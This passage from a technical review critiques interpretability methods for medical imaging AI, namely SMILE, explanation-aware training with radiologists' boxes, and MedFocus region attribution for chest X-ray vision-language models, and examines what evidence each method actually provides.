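The intervention changes a number in an added layer, not the image, so it shows how the new classifier uses the score called "ascites" but not whether the original network responded to fluid. The original system was 89% accurate on the ordinary ultrasound test set, so it and the new classifier must disagree on at least 4% of the images. Thapa and colleagues had specialists review the concepts, but their tables report results only for the final predictions. In the sheep study, the final predictions stayed just as accurate when the concept scores had lost their meaning.

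### Building the explanation in during training

Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026), in *SMILE*, use an information bottleneck for diagnoses that combine several kinds of data. For each kind, a selector network keeps k elements, such as image patches or blood values, and sets the rest to zero. An encoder turns what is left into a vector, and the classifier works from the combined vectors. Training minimises

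−I(Y;Z̄) + β Σ I(Z̃ᵐ;Zᵐ)

where Y is the diagnosis and Z̄ stands for the combined vectors. Zᵐ and Z̃ᵐ are the vectors for data of type m before and after the selection. The fit and compression terms do the same jobs as in IBA, but SMILE estimates the compression term from the similarities between patients' vectors.

In one test, SMILE predicted which Covid-19 patients would become severely ill, using 30 of 100 CT image patches and 20 of 81 clinical values. Its accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best earlier method. Clinical values have names, so a user can correctly say that the classifier received the patient's C-reactive protein level, a marker of inflammation. Because the patches have no names, Yang and colleagues identified the lung abnormalities in them by eye.

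The classifier may not use every value that the selectors pass to it. The selectors and the classifier are also trained together, so, as with VIBI, the choice of patches could convey the diagnosis regardless of what the patches contain.

Yang and colleagues support SMILE's selection of genes by citing studies that link those genes to the disease. This is weak evidence without a comparison with genes that SMILE did not select, since a large literature will contain links for many genes. In the Alzheimer's experiment, they defend the selected microRNAs by citing their association with breast cancer, presumably by mistake. They are more careful about brain scans of people with depression. SMILE selected substantially overlapping areas in depressed and healthy people, so Yang and colleagues warn against reading the maps as markers that distinguish the two groups.

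When only the highlighted image regions remained, the class probability on the Covid-19 data fell by 30.2% for SMILE, compared with 36.4% for LIME and 48.1% for SHAP, two methods that explain a network after training. But LIME and SHAP explained a different network with the same encoders, so the result depends on the networks as well as the explanations. SMILE also has an advantage in this test because its classifier learned to work from selected patches.

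Explanation-aware training instead uses regions that experts have marked. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, trained DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays with radiologists' boxes. The loss has two parts:

L = L_BCE + α L_exp

L_BCE is the usual cross-entropy for a yes-or-no diagnosis. At every training step, they compute L_exp by making a Grad-CAM map of each X-ray with a marked finding, keeping the brighter half of the map and comparing its position with the boxes. The weight α controls how strongly this comparison influences the network.

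Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks, covering seven findings, eight versions of the loss and four values of α. They report that the maps agreed better with the boxes while accuracy stayed about the same. The best α depends on the aim, because a value that makes the heat cover more of a box can also put more heat outside the box.

If such a network's map concentrates on the area a radiologist marked, that is only weak evidence that the network relies on that area, because training rewarded it for producing that kind of map. The network might learn to move its Grad-CAM heat into the box and still use evidence elsewhere. Hesse and colleagues saw something similar with skin lesions, where a penalty removed the attribution from coloured patches but the network continued to use their absence. The boxes are also rough, so they include healthy tissue and sometimes a chest drain.

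Since SMILE and explanation-aware training both shape the model that they explain, their maps cannot show what an existing system does.

### Changing the image and watching the answer

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, test the evidence by changing the X-ray. They first needed images for which they had reason to believe that a model used a particular area. They took findings that experts had marked with boxes in three datasets and asked vision-language models questions such as "Is there evidence of atelectasis in the image?" (Atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung.) A case had to pass three checks:

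1. The model answers the question correctly.
2. The answer changes when RadEdit, an image-editing model, removes the finding from the box.
3. The answer stays the same when RadEdit makes similar edits outside the box.

The second check shows that the model's answer depended on something in the box, and the third makes it less likely that any edit at all would have changed the answer. The model may still have also used evidence outside the box. Xiong and colleagues used 6,170 questions and six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to obtain 1,880 cases in which the model answered directly and 2,060 in which it reasoned step by step first.

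They then compared how well 11 existing attribution methods found the boxes. The methods work by reading attention, computing gradients, hiding parts of the image or asking the model to point out its own evidence. None of them is an information bottleneck, so the results don't show how well IBA or M2IB would do.

MedFocus starts from 11 named regions, including the heart, each lung and the collarbones. It finds them in a new X-ray by matching it to a normal X-ray with known outlines, using a technique called unbalanced optimal transport. This technique looks for the way to rearrange the brightness in one image to match the other with the least total movement, weighting each movement by the square of its distance. Disease can change the total amount of bright tissue, so the technique may also add or remove brightness, at a penalty.

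To locate the heart in a new image, for example, MedFocus follows the sand that starts inside the heart outline and takes the smallest area that receives 75% of it. MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, then cleans up the new outline. Every region therefore has a name before the test begins.

Next, MedFocus blacks out a box around each region in turn and measures how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. For an answer of T tokens, the score of region c is

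Δ_c = Σ max(0, log p(y_t | original image) − log p(y_t | image without c))

where the sum runs over the tokens y_t, and each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. Suppose that the answer "yes" has a probability of 0.90, which falls to 0.30 without the heart and to 0.80 without the left lung. The scores are then ln(0.90/0.30) = 1.10 and ln(0.90/0.80) = 0.12, so MedFocus names the heart. It also tests four pairs, such as both lungs together. If no region lowers the probability by more than a quarter, it reports the whole image.

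The table shows the overlap (IoU) with the experts' boxes for direct answers:

| Dataset | MedFocus | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|
| ImaGenome | 54.3% | 39.2% (gradient-weighted attention) |
| PadChest-GR | 33.0% | 22.7% (gradient-weighted attention) |
| VinDr-CXR | 14.9% | 13.6% (occlusion) |

Gradient-weighted attention covered practically 100% of the experts' boxes, probably because it marked nearly the whole image, and it beat the other ten existing methods on two of the three datasets. This is a poor result for heatmaps, since the model demonstrably needed the boxed area in these cases.

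MedFocus's lead is partly due to how the methods were tested. Xiong and colleagues took its 11 regions from ImaGenome, which links findings to those same regions, and MedFocus led by 15 percentage points on that dataset. On VinDr-CXR, where the boxes surround the findings, it led by only about one point. The fixed threshold used to turn heatmaps into boxes also lowered the existing methods' scores. With a threshold tuned for each method and model, the average overlap of Integrated Gradients rose from 13.2% to 26.4%, compared with 37.9% for MedFocus.

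The researchers also blacked out a box of the same size elsewhere in the X-ray, to check that the answers did not change merely because the image looked unnatural. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 when the selected region was blacked out and 0.57 when the other box was. The gap is wide, although some difference was inevitable because MedFocus selects the region with the largest effect.

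The regions MedFocus names are often broad. For direct answers on ImaGenome, it selected the left lung in 75% of cases and the right lung in 74%, often together. If the question is about a small nodule, "both lungs" explains little. The user can say that the answer depended more on the lungs than on any other listed region, but the model may have responded to the nodule, a drain or the texture of the tissue. Xiong and colleagues note that their selection of cases may also exclude evidence that no box captures, such as the ratio of the heart's width to the chest's.

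In the first stage of the study, RadEdit removed only the finding, which is a more specific test than covering it with a black box. Only about 10% of the correct direct answers passed both image checks. This may be partly because every question was about a finding that was present, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been right without looking at the image. RadEdit may also have left traces of some findings, or changed more than it should have.

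In each of the other cases, the expert's box still had a correct medical name and the model's answer was still right. Naming a region therefore does not prove that the model used the named feature. A stronger test is to change only that feature in the image and see whether the output changes.
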